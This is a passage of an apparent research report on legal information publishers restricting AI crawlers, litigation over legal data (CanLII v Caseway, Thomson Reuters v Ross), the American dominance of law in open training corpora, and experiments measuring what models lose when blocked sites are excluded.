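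CanLII claimed that Caseway had breached CanLII's terms of use and infringed its copyright. It based the copyright claim on the work it puts into the documents, such as curating, cataloguing and annotating them. CanLII also asked for punitive damages.

Caseway's chief executive, Alistair Vigier, accused CanLII of "monopolizing access to publicly available data". Canadian Lawyer's *The Caseway lawsuit* defends CanLII by distinguishing public access from commercial use. It argues that if companies can profit from CanLII's work without paying for it, they may undermine the free service that everyone else relies on. Vigier's complaint is stronger against CanLII than it would be against an ordinary database, because CanLII is the only free online source of decisions for many Canadian courts and tribunals.

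CanLII and Caseway settled on confidential terms in March 2026. Zhang and Wang note in *CanLII and Caseway Reportedly Settle AI Copyright Dispute* that no court therefore tested the allegations. It remains undecided whether Caseway copied the records at all, whether CanLII's cataloguing gives it copyright in its versions of public judgments, and whether the site's terms bind a company that scrapes it without agreeing to them.

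A trial might not have settled the broader question of whether AI developers may use free legal databases. Stephens points out in *Copyright, AI and the Legal Profession (Who Blinked?)* that Caseway did not argue that CanLII's content was in the public domain, or that using it was fair dealing, Canada's narrower counterpart to American fair use. The dispute therefore gives other developers neither permission nor a precedent. Meanwhile, CanLII has introduced its own AI search assistant.

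### A block page in place of federal rules

The US government publishes new and proposed federal rules in the Federal Register, a daily journal, and current regulations in the eCFR, a continuously updated online code. When either site classifies a visitor as a program, it returns a page headed "Request Access" instead of the document. eCFR's *Request Access* gives "aggressive automated scraping" as the reason and directs programs to the sites' developer interfaces. A human visitor can solve a CAPTCHA to gain access from the same network address for about three months.

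This is active blocking, but the page has no special rule for AI. It also does not show which crawlers the sites block, and they may well allow some large ones, such as those of search engines.

The sites restrict how some programs collect the text, not how it is used. According to eCFR's *Developer Resources*, the Government Publishing Office offers the regulations as bulk files, and the eCFR's interfaces require no registration key. A developer can get all the federal regulations with little effort, but a corpus made only from Common Crawl could still lack them.

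It is unclear when the blocking began. Stanford University's web archive holds a copy of the Federal Register's *Request Access* page at an address stamped 2016, but the archive may have captured it later. If the 2016 date is right, the block predates GPTBot by about seven years. In the Stanford copy, human visitors had to request access only once per network address, so the three-month limit appears to have been added later.

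The Stanford file also shows how a block page can get into an archive unnoticed. The file is titled "the rulemaking process" but contains only the Federal Register's block page. A data archive at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has saved a copy of the block page too. Crawlers store whatever a server returns, so unless they check for errors, they save the block page instead of the document.

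A researcher who counts pages by web address would then record a page from an official source, even though it contains no law. Developers' quality filters might discard such a short page, or deduplication might reduce thousands of copies to one. Two stray files are too few to show how often this happens in training corpora, but they are a good reason to check the text of archived pages as well as their addresses.

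### Headnotes and building standards

American courts have no copyright in their judgments, but publishers can own what they write about them. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, claims no copyright in judges' opinions but does claim it in its headnotes, which are short summaries of an opinion's points of law. Its editors generally stay close to the court's wording, but they must make each headnote understandable to someone who hasn't read the opinion.

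Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language questions with passages from court opinions. It already had about ten million opinions free of copyright, but its system also needed examples of questions with good and bad answers. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos as examples, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, graded from "great" to "irrelevant". The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The passages they graded "great" were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes.

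Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020. The trial court found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection. Ross's copying was not fair use, because Ross used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and aimed to compete directly with Westlaw.

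Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea. The objection has some force, since an accurate one-sentence summary of a legal rule leaves a writer little freedom. But Ross's memos closely followed the wording of the 2,243 headnotes, while the opinions used quite different words, so there was more than one way to express at least those points.

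The ruling stands for now. Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had "asked the wrong question" throughout (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026, and Ross's lawyers plan to go to the Supreme Court (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*).

The decision protects a publisher's summaries but does not stop anyone from training a model on the opinions. Ross's system returned existing passages and wrote no new text, so the case leaves open whether training a chatbot on headnotes would be fair use. If courts extend the ruling to chatbots, developers could still train on American case law but would need permission to use much of the best commentary on it.

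American lawmakers often require buildings to meet a technical standard that a private organisation wrote, without reprinting the standard in the statute. A crawler can copy the entire statute and still miss what the standard requires. ASTM International, a non-profit that writes such standards, sued UpCodes, a company that posts them online for free.

The Third Circuit ruled on 7 April 2026 that UpCodes could keep the standards online while the case continues. The U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v UpCodes Inc* (2026) explains that the appeals court found no abuse of discretion in the trial court's view that the posting was probably fair use. That test is fairly easy for a trial court's decision to pass. The case concerns copies for people to read, and the court did not rule on AI training.

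Ross relied on the UpCodes decision in its own appeal. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit probes fair use in Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*, written before the Ross ruling, explains why that decision might not help Ross. UpCodes published only the law, and ASTM had failed to prove that this damaged its market, whereas Ross had copied a publisher's summaries to compete with that publisher. The two decisions are therefore compatible, and together they make it easier to reuse the law than to reuse commentary on it.

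### Weighing the reasons for restricting access

Only NZLII's clauses of June 2025 are clearly a response to AI. AustLII and CanLII restrict copying by robots of any kind, and the eCFR and the Federal Register restrict scraping by any program. CanLII sued an AI company, but to enforce general terms. A corpus may therefore lack a country's judgments because of restrictions much older than the wave of AI restrictions that began in 2023. New ways to refuse AI training, such as the robots.txt entry that OpenAI and Anthropic now support, will not reopen these collections, because a publisher that bars every robot would still have to decide to let training crawlers in.

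Privacy is a good reason to keep many judgments out of training. People in a divorce or a criminal trial did not choose to have their lives described in a public document, and courts sometimes anonymise a judgment years later. A search engine can then drop the old version from its index, but a developer cannot easily remove one document from a trained model. Privacy concerns led AustLII to exclude search engines, and they apply even more strongly to training crawlers.

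The privacy argument does not apply to statutes, which rarely name private individuals, yet NZLII's ban covers them too. The ban on retrieval is also difficult to justify on privacy grounds, because an agent that opens a judgment on the live site reads the version the court currently allows, with any names already removed. NZLII may fear that such systems keep copies, since its policy expressly forbids storing and reusing results, but it could ban storage and still allow a single visit.

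The licence conditions that AustLII mentions are harder to assess, because its policy does not set them out. If courts do forbid AustLII to pass on their judgments, a developer or government that wants wider access should ask the courts for it. AustLII supports courts in supplying documents to all publishers on the same basis.

Scraping can also slow down a site or raise its costs, and a non-profit has little money to spare. The eCFR's approach seems better than a complete ban because it directs programs to an interface built for them. A paid licence could address the separate complaint that AI companies profit from a free service, without closing the collection. However, small non-profits may not have the staff to negotiate with large developers.

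The principle that people should be able to read the law they must obey weighs against all these reasons. LawNext's *Third Circuit rules that UpCodes publication of incorporated building standards is likely fair use* (2026) describes the dispute over building standards as part of a long-running fight about that right. AustLII, CanLII and the National Archives can reply that they already honour the principle, since anyone can read their collections for free.

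That reply is weaker if people increasingly ask an AI system about the law instead of looking it up. Andrew Mowbray, AustLII's executive director, made a similar point when announcing the agreement with LexisNexis. "Free access to law", he said, "means something different in 2026" than it did thirty years ago, because users now expect AI to help with their research. AustLII's answer is to build its own tools. These may help people who come to AustLII, but not a tenant who asks ChatGPT, which will answer despite the block, using whatever other sources it has.

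On balance, the publishers have a reasonable case for keeping judgments with personal details out of training corpora, but a weak case for blocking AI access to statutes and regulations or for refusing an agent that requests a single current document.

### Access by jurisdiction

The table compares the stated rules for each collection. Actual robots.txt files and server settings may be stricter or looser.

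| Jurisdiction and collection | Human reading | Search indexing | AI training | Bulk data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: AustLII | Free | Case law closed, other material open | No AI clause in AustLII's own policy, but crawlers barred from case law; NZLII's policy describes a block on AI use of everything | Not offered; AustLII refers publishers to the original sources |
| New Zealand: NZLII | Free | Case law closed, other material open | Banned for the whole collection, as is retrieval, without a written agreement | Not offered; NZLII refers publishers to the original sources |
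| England and Wales: Find Case Law | Free | Closed | Needs a separate licence, with no application fee | Available through an interface; bulk analysis needs the same licence |
| Canada: CanLII | Free | Only where robots.txt or the page's code allows it | No AI clause in the terms described above, but bulk copying needs written consent | Needs written consent |
| United States: eCFR and Federal Register | Free, sometimes after a CAPTCHA | No separate rule on the block page | No ban on the block page, but programs must use the interfaces | eCFR: bulk files and interfaces without a key; Federal Register: interfaces |

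## Which countries' law, and whose copies of it, remain in training data

When an official source blocks AI crawlers, copies of the same law remain on other websites and in collections compiled without web crawling. Researchers can check which of these copies reach a training corpus only if the corpus is open, meaning that its makers publish the text or describe its sources. American law dominates most of these open corpora, and did before websites began to block AI crawlers.

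### Legal text in open corpora

Only about one page in a thousand in mC4, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, has legal content. *MultiLegalPile* (Niklaus, Matoshi and colleagues, 2023) reached this figure by searching for pages with legal citations such as "Art. 5" or "§ 8". Developers who want more law than that have to add it from dedicated collections, and their choice of collections largely determines which countries' law a model is trained on.

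*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) is an early example. This 825 GiB English corpus includes a single collection of law, FreeLaw, which contains 51 GiB of opinions from US federal and state courts. The opinions come from CourtListener, a free database that an American non-profit offers for bulk download. Each pass through the corpus includes FreeLaw one and a half times, so it makes up 6.1% of the training text. The corpus also includes European Parliament debates, but no collection of any country's statutes.

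Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) assembled *Pile of Law*, a much broader collection of 256 GB from 35 sources, including statutes, regulations, court filings and contracts. They concentrated on the United States because they knew its legal system and could get data for it. Niklaus and colleagues describe a later version as 99% American, with the rest from Canada and the European Union.

MultiLegalPile was an attempt to widen the coverage. It has 689 GB of text in 24 languages from 17 jurisdictions, but 292 GB is Pile of Law, and about half of all tokens are still American. Another 179 GB is EU law, and 106 GB comes from pages found in mC4. The remaining 112 GB comes from national collections, where Brazilian judgments account for 12.6 billion of the 24.2 billion words. The Danish collections have about 0.9 billion words and the Bulgarian one 0.3 billion. Brazil is the only non-European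 country in these national collections, so Indian, Nigerian or Australian law can have entered the corpus only through stray web pages.

*The Cambridge Law Corpus* (Östling, Sargeant and colleagues, 2023) describes a corpus of English case law with 258,146 cases from 53 courts and tribunals, or about 0.8 billion tokens. A legal technology company supplied the cases. The corpus excludes Scottish and Northern Irish courts. Only researchers at universities and similar institutions may use it, after ethical clearance, so it does little to bring English judgments into general-purpose models.

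Since 2024, several teams have built corpora from public-domain and openly licensed text to avoid copyright disputes. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) draws on 30 sources. Its case law is all American and totals 77 GB after filtering. The corpus also has 36 GB from the US Government Publishing Office and 5 GB of federal rulemaking documents. The only comparable British material is 9.6 GB of parliamentary debates, which are not law.

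The KL3M corpus is about 96% American by token count. Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025), in *The KL3M Data Project*, count 1,348 billion tokens, including 52.4 billion from the EU's Official Journal and 2.1 billion of UK legislation. The American material is mostly company filings with the US securities regulator (975 billion tokens), along with court papers and other official documents. The federal statutes and regulations in force, from the US Code and the eCFR, come to only 0.2 billion tokens, about a tenth as many as UK legislation.

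Common Corpus, a dataset of about two trillion tokens, is the main exception to American dominance. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) lists about 368 billion tokens of legal and administrative text, of which 201 billion come from the US patent office. EU collections supply 62% of the rest, US court opinions 22% and French official data 15%.

These percentages overstate the amount of distinct European law, because the EU publishes its legislation in 24 languages. The largest EU collection has 65 billion tokens. If each language has a similar share, that is less than 3 billion tokens of distinct law, compared with 36 billion of US opinions. France is also the only member state whose national law has its own collection. Common Corpus therefore contains a great deal of EU law in Danish but might not include Denmark's rules on rental deposits.

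The table summarises the legal part of each corpus. Some teams measured bytes and others tokens, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Corpus | Legal and official text | Jurisdictions | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (2021) | 51 GiB of court opinions | US | All |
| Pile of Law (2022) | 256 GB | US, with a little from Canada and the EU | 99% in a later version |
| MultiLegalPile (2023) | 689 GB | 17, mostly European | About half |
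| Cambridge Law Corpus (2023) | 5 GB of judgments | UK, without Scottish and Northern Irish courts | None |
| KL3M (2025) | 1,348 billion tokens, mostly company filings | US, EU, UK | 96% |
| Common Pile (2025) | 77 GB of case law | US | All |
| Common Corpus (2025) | 167 billion tokens without patent documents | EU, US, France, international bodies | 22% |

### What commercial developers disclose

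Developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training corpora, so outsiders cannot draw up the same table for ChatGPT or Claude. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored developers on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. New questions and newly included companies may explain part of the fall. But training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* notes that they also tended to score poorly on data in the two earlier editions.

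The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary must name the crawlers used, give the collection period and describe the scraped content. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a further duty to list "the top 10% of all domain names" from which the developer took text. This list could show whether a gazette or a legal information institute was a major source, but not which version of a statute the developer had or how many copies came from smaller sites.

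Many summaries are hard to find or missing. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, reports that even Google's and Anthropic's summaries took a long manual search to find. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists models for which the group could find no summary, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

The published summaries give the size of training data only in bands too broad to show how much Danish or New Zealand law a model was trained on. Maynard compared eleven summaries and found six in the top band, "more than 10 trillion tokens", which includes both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3-3B, a small open model.

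Open corpora are the best available, though imperfect, guide to commercial ones. Both draw on the public web, where English predominates. But commercial developers run their own crawlers and can buy data, so they may hold collections of foreign law that no open corpus has.

### Why some law survives a block

Republished copies can supply a whole dataset of statutes. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) describes a dataset of American state law, with 3.0 billion characters of statutes and 1.8 billion of regulations. Its makers took all of it from the republisher Justia, after finding that the states' own digital codes had no common format. The dataset would have been the same if every state legislature had blocked crawlers, as long as Justia and its suppliers could still get the text.

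Some law enters training corpora without a crawler. Harvard's law library and its partners scanned about 40,000 printed volumes of American decisions for the Caselaw Access Project, according to *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025). The scans cover 6.7 million cases from about 360 years. Both Common Pile and Common Corpus include them, and no court could have prevented this by changing its robots.txt file. Kandpal and colleagues also collected federal documents through the Government Publishing Office's API, so the block page on the Federal Register's website did not affect their collection.

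Collections of this kind overlap very little with web crawls. Langlais and colleagues examined the 1,000 largest domains in FineWeb and found less than 2% of the pages and 1% of the domain names in Common Corpus. One reason is that crawls mostly store web pages, while Common Corpus has many large PDF files. If a court publishes its judgments as PDFs, a crawl may save only the page that lists them.

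Judgments have fewer open copies, and a rough estimate is possible for Canada. *Introducing the A2AJ's Canadian Legal Data* (2025) presents an open alternative to CanLII that contains over 116,000 decisions and over 5,000 statutes and regulations. In its lawsuit against Caseway, CanLII alleged that Caseway copied 3.5 million records. If a record is roughly one document, the open collection is about 3% of that size. The share of CanLII's records that is openly available is probably higher, since courts also publish decisions on their own sites, but the open collection evidently lacks most of what CanLII holds.

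### A country's share after blocking

A simple formula combines the effects of blocks and copies. Let T be the amount of a country's legal text online before any block, b the fraction of it on blocked sites, and m the fraction of that blocked text that also exists on open sites. The country then loses only the blocked text without an open copy, which is T × b × (1 − m). Dividing what remains by the total that remains for all countries gives country j's share of the legal text in the corpus:

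sⱼ = Tⱼ(1 − bⱼ(1 − mⱼ)) / Σₖ Tₖ(1 − bₖ(1 − mₖ))

These figures are invented. Suppose country A has 80 units of legal text, half of it on blocked sites, and 90% of that half is also on open sites. Country B has 20 units, 90% of it on blocked sites, and only 20% of that blocked text is also on open sites.

A keeps 80 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 76 units. B keeps 20 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 5.6 units. B's share falls from 20% to 5.6 / 81.6, or about 7%.

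Changing one number at a time shows what causes the fall:

| Invented scenario | A's remaining text | B's remaining text | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocks | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| The example above | 76 | 5.6 | 6.9% |
| A's sites block as much as B's (b = 0.9) | 72.8 | 5.6 | 7.1% |
| B's blocked text has as many open copies as A's (m = 0.9) | 76 | 18.2 | 19.3% |

If both countries block 90% of their text, B's share hardly recovers. If B's law is copied as widely as A's, nearly all of the loss disappears. With these numbers, the difference in copying matters far more than the difference in blocking. A corpus could therefore still overrepresent countries with many republishers even if every country had the same crawler rules.

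A country's share also doesn't measure how much legal text it has lost. In the original example, B loses 72% of its legal text and A loses 5%. If every country lost 72% instead, all the shares would stay the same, but models would have much less law to learn from.

A researcher would have to measure b and m to apply the formula to real countries. Nobody appears to have done this for law, though republished copies have kept much news text in a corpus after newspapers blocked crawlers. The formula also assumes that crawlers obey every block, and it ignores pages that archives collected earlier. If developers obtain a country's law in bulk, b is effectively zero for that text, whatever the website's rules. Most importantly, the formula treats an open copy as a full replacement for the official text, which it may not be.

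### How copies differ from the official text

A copy of a law may lack later amendments. Langlais and colleagues describe their EUR-Lex collection as 57,000 pieces of EU legislation from a dataset that other researchers compiled in 2010 and developed further in 2019. If nobody has updated the text since, a corpus released in 2025 contains these laws as they stood in 2019 or earlier. The Caselaw Access Project's scans also stop at 2020, so they can include a precedent but not the later decision that overruled it. Newer decisions from CourtListener fill part of that gap in the two corpora that combine both sources.

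Even an official text may not state the current rule. Gazettes print a law as enacted and later print each amendment separately. A consolidated version merges the amendments into a single current text. The KL3M corpus has 14.8 billion tokens from the Federal Register, where new US federal rules first appear, and 0.14 billion from the consolidated eCFR, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Part of this gap comes from the notices and long explanations that the Federal Register also prints. A model trained on this corpus therefore learns from far more text about how rules were made than text of the rules in force.

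The amendment to the imaginary ministry's deposit cap might say only "in section 4, for 'two months' substitute 'one month'". A model has to connect the amendment with the original regulation to learn the current cap, whereas a consolidated text states the cap directly.

Old copies of judgments can remain after a court anonymises or withdraws them, and how often this happens depends on the country. Henderson and colleagues explain that German judgments leave out identifying details from the start, and that Germany seals almost all criminal records after a set time. Canada may seal a record after a period of good behaviour. US federal courts almost never remove a criminal case from the public record, so old copies of American judgments are less likely to conflict with a court's later decision.

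The Cambridge Law Corpus allows anyone to request the removal of a case, and researchers who use it must promise to delete data on request. This works because its makers know who has the corpus. Nobody can recall a corpus that thousands of people have downloaded freely, so a withdrawn judgment may stay in it for years. Someone would have to compare the judgments in an open corpus with the versions now on the courts' websites to find out how common this is.

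Some copies of the law in training data are translations. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) uses a bilingual training set built from six acts that matter for the Bangladesh bar exam, with English text from the government's website and Bangla text from a private company. The acts date from 1860 to 1908, when British India legislated in English, so the Bangla text is presumably a translation. A model trained on it learns the company's wording, which may differ from the English original on points that lawyers argue about. The researchers also used Google's Gemini to convert each act into structured data, which could have introduced more errors.

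Scanning introduces errors too. The Caselaw Access Project's software misread some of the printed pages, and people later corrected many of the mistakes. Such errors matter more in legal text than in ordinary prose, because a misread digit in a statute or citation can point to a different section.

Commentary is the substitute furthest from the official text. Niklaus and colleagues found legal pages in mC4 by searching for citations such as "§ 8", which appear in law firms' articles as well as in statutes. In their first attempt, only 20% of the English pages they sampled were legal text. Refining the search raised this to 85%, but that figure does not separate statutes from articles about them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier analyses which found that C4 contains a lot of text from Wikipedia, patents and American news. If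 a country has few open legal sites, a model may therefore learn its rules mainly from encyclopedia entries or foreign newspapers.

These defects can accumulate along a chain of copies. The makers of the state-law dataset took American regulations from Justia, which had obtained them from another company, Fastcase. Each step can add delay or error, and a reader of the final dataset sees only its text. The Canadian A2AJ dataset is better documented, since it labels its text "unofficial" and gives a date for each document. But a developer who trains only on the text discards the label, so the model cannot learn which version it was trained on.

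### Causes of the tilt other than blocking

Training data favored American law before publishers began blocking AI crawlers, so the blocking cannot have caused the imbalance. The Pile, whose only collection of law is American, appeared more than two years before OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot, in 2023. Pile of Law also appeared before GPTBot. Much of the law in both datasets came from sources that offer it for download, so crawler rules had little effect on what law they included.

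The timing does not rule out older blocks that apply to all robots, such as AustLII's ban on crawling case law, and some indirect evidence fits that explanation. Niklaus and colleagues describe LexFiles, a 2023 corpus of English-language law from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, India, the EU and the Council of Europe. Australia and New Zealand are missing, and in each country the dominant free database keeps crawlers away from judgments. However, LexFiles includes Canada even though CanLII restricts bulk copying, and Australia may be missing for unrelated reasons.

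Language explains part of the imbalance between countries. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) reports that 42% of the content in a late-2025 Common Crawl snapshot was in English, followed by Russian at 6.5%. English-only filters widen the gap. But language can't explain why an English-language corpus has American judgments and no Australian, Indian or Nigerian ones. *AtlasNLP* (2026), a survey of datasets for language research, points out that English is so widespread that a dataset's language reveals little about which country it represents. Only 18% of the dataset records it examined explicitly state a country.

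Official publishing policy can affect how much text a corpus has in a language more than the number of speakers does. Common Corpus has 3.6 billion tokens of Maltese, compared with 2.7 billion of Arabic and 2.2 billion of Chinese, probably because the EU publishes its law in Maltese. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the EU's domain, europa.eu, is also among the most frequent in Common Crawl, so web crawls collect its pages on a large scale too. A small country can have a strong presence in a corpus if an official publisher keeps its texts open, although most of the Maltese text is EU law, not Malta's own.

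A country's share of legal datasets also probably depends more on how much it publishes than on its population or amount of litigation. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) draws on a collection of 165 million court decisions from official open registries in 20 jurisdictions. Ukraine supplies 134 million of them, or 81%, while Poland supplies 2.8 million and France 0.7 million. France has more people than Ukraine, and no plausible difference in how often people go to court could produce a ratio of almost 200 to 1. Brazil's large share of MultiLegalPile also supports this explanation. By contrast, an audit of general text, speech and video datasets, cited in *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025), found that less than 0.2% of the data on average came from South America.

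The Caselaw Access Project has about 26 times as many US cases as the Cambridge Law Corpus has UK cases, although the United States has only five or six times the population of England and Wales. Differences between the court systems and the two projects' methods may explain some of this gap. Östling and colleagues attribute the limited availability of UK judgments to strong privacy protection, a lack of anonymisation and no standard format. South Korean courts anonymise judgments as they write them, which makes it easier to release a corpus.

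Copyright and licensing also favour American law. Works that US federal employees write as part of their job have no copyright, so a developer who accepts only public-domain text can use them. Other countries' law may be just as free to read but come with conditions on its use. For example, the Czech judgments in MultiLegalPile, like the corpus as a whole, have a licence that forbids commercial use. A developer that follows such licences strictly, as Apertus's developers do, would have to leave the judgments out. The developers who are most careful about permission therefore cannot use parts of the corpora with the widest coverage of national law.

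Filtering can reduce American material as well. Kandpal and colleagues began with 74.5 GB from the Government Publishing Office, and their filters removed about half of it. They then weighted each source by how useful it seemed for training, including only a quarter of the remaining Publishing Office text and repeating the rulemaking documents six times. As a result, the rulemaking documents supply 0.76% of the training tokens and the Publishing Office text supplies 0.23%, although the Publishing Office is the larger source. UK parliamentary debates, also repeated six times, supply 1.44%, compared with 1.94% for all American case law. A developer's weighting of sources can thus change a country's share at least as much as a publisher's block can.

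Together, these causes account for most of the imbalance between countries in open corpora, even without AI blocking. Publication policy and reuse terms seem to matter most, since they explain differences between countries that share a language or have similar populations. New blocks could still worsen the imbalance in corpora made from web crawls, especially for recent judgments with no other open copy. To separate the effect of blocking from that of the other causes, researchers could track a country's official pages and their unofficial copies in successive Common Crawl snapshots from before and after its publishers began blocking crawlers. They could then compare the changes with those in a country whose publishers did not block them.

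## What models lose when blocked sites are left out of training

To test whether leaving out blocked sites makes a model worse, researchers can train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes those sites, then give both the same questions. Fan and colleagues did this in 2025 and called the difference in performance the data compliance gap. They found almost no gap in general knowledge and a small one in medicine, but they did not test law.

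### How the experiment worked

Fan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb. They checked each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025 for rules that applied to eleven AI crawlers or to the asterisk, which covers any crawler not listed by name, and removed the pages those rules blocked. The filtered corpus had 8% fewer tokens and almost the same mix of topics, with slightly less news and science and slightly more personal blogs.

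They then trained a model from scratch on each version. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. Both were trained on 100 billion tokens, so the second model's training data had other pages in place of the blocked ones. The comparison therefore measures what a model learns from the blocked pages that it wouldn't learn from other pages.

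The second method takes less computing. The team gave a model already trained on filtered text a short final stage of training, in which the adjustments to the model get steadily smaller. One version of this stage used only filtered text. The others added back the blocked pages of news, medical, or maths and science sites. The team ran the final stage on a model trained on 90 billion tokens and on one trained on 1.6 trillion. This method only approximates the gap, because the model is trained on the blocked pages late.

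Neither method can detect the effect of an old block. If Common Crawl never included AustLII's judgments, they are missing from both corpora, and the experiment would show no gap even if a model could have learned a lot from them.

### Small gaps and noisy scores

On ten standard tests of general knowledge and language, the model trained with the blocked sites averaged 42.5% and the one trained without them 42.8%. The team then removed 1,158 news publishers from the filtered corpus, which cut another 4% of its tokens, and trained a third model. That model averaged 42.6%.

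The filtered model's tiny lead comes from one test, Winogrande, which measures how well a model identifies what a pronoun refers to. The filtered model scored 57.5% on it, and the other model scored 52.2%. On the remaining nine tests, the filtered model was about 0.3 points behind. Neither difference is large enough to mean much.

These tests show very little about the models' knowledge of law. One of them, MMLU, includes law questions, mostly on American law, but the team reports a single score for all its subjects. Both models scored 32.0%, where guessing would give 25%.

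The losses were clearer on Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual questions by type. The filtered model did worse on facts from tables, lists and databases, and on claims altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that blocked science and medical sites hold many structured facts and that newspapers help models resist falsehoods. Both weaknesses could matter in law, where a rule may be one figure in a fee schedule and a plausible mistake may change only that figure. However, the gaps were smaller in models trained for longer. Removing all the news publishers made no difference on questions about political claims and about facts that change over time, where newspapers should help most.

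The medical results come from the second method. The table shows scores with and without the blocked medical sites in the final stage.

| Total training | Test | Without blocked medical sites | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion tokens | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | 57.4% | 57.0% |
| 100 billion tokens | Pinocchio, health and science | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| 1.7 trillion tokens | PubMedQA | 61.4% | 63.0% |
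| 1.7 trillion tokens | Pinocchio, health and science | 44.5% | 46.9% |

The evidence for this gap, which Fan and colleagues call noticeable, is fairly weak. PubMedQA has 500 test questions, so the 1.6-point gain after longer training is eight more correct answers, and the score fell after shorter training. The 2.4-point gain on Pinocchio is more convincing, although adding maths and science sites also raised that score by 1.1 points.

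Medicine may also stand out because there was more medical text to add back. Among the 50 sites that lost the most pages, the medical ones held about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for news and 1.4 billion for maths and science. Leaving out a large collection of legal text might therefore have an effect that leaving out a small one would not.

### Republished text as an explanation

Fan and colleagues think leaving out news made so little difference because other sites republish it. Their search for fifty-word matches supports this. Three quarters of the matches with *The New York Times* survived the filter. Matches with Medical Xpress, a health news site, fell even less, from 0.702% of documents to 0.637%. Much of what Medical Xpress publishes comes from other sources. One of its articles, about a blood test for chronic fatigue syndrome, came from Stanford's medical school and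 also appeared on another health site that allows crawlers.

This evidence is indirect because it shows that copies remained in the corpus, but not that the model learned from them. Testing whether it did would have required removing the copies too and checking whether the scores fell.

The researchers ran one test on the content of a blocked source, using a language model to write 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions about *New York Times* articles. The model trained with the blocked sites answered 28.9% correctly, the model trained without them 27.5%, and the model trained without any of the listed news publishers 27.3%. Guessing gives 25%, so leaving out sites could lower the score by only about four points. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o answered 89.8% correctly without seeing the articles.

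A gap invisible at 1.5 billion parameters could therefore be substantial in a large model. It could also stay small, since a large model may learn the same facts from fewer copies. Fan and colleagues leave this question open.

### How often a model must see a fact

A block matters most if it removes a large part of what a model could read about a fact. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models answered more accurately when there were more such documents. The paper reported both correlational and causal evidence. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training data.

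Models are much larger now, but they still know rare facts less well than common ones. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), Smith, Shock and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study, scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32.

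They fitted a formula to 16 of the models:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores. Where the curve is steepest, a tenfold fall in S lowers quality by about 0.46 / 4, or 0.12. If legal text behaved the same way, quality would fall by at most about 0.06 for the invented country in the previous section, which lost 72% of its legal text.

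That estimate is very rough. Smith and colleagues did not see any model's training data, so S is only a stand-in for how often a topic appears there. They also compared different topics instead of removing text about one topic, and call for experiments that vary only frequency. The formula does not cover law, which nobody has tested this way.

Blocks affect coverage of some rules more than others. If a hundred sites mention the two-month deposit cap, the ministry's block removes only one of them, but if a tribunal's decision is on a single site, a block there removes the decision entirely. A modest average loss can therefore include the complete loss of many individual decisions.

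Smith and colleagues found that small models recalled mainly famous papers, while larger models also recalled less famous ones. The correct references from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Similarly, models probably learn leading judgments first, because later judgments and textbooks keep repeating them.

Variety of wording matters as well as the number of documents. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reviews experiments in which researchers inserted fictional facts into training text. The models learned each fact through many small adjustments, which faded unless the fact came up again. In other experiments it covers, models recalled facts much better after training on several different wordings of them. Ten identical copies of a statute may therefore help less than one copy and a few articles that explain it,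 especially as deduplication removes most identical copies. Models are less likely to learn a rule well if nobody writes about it, even if its official text stays in the corpus.

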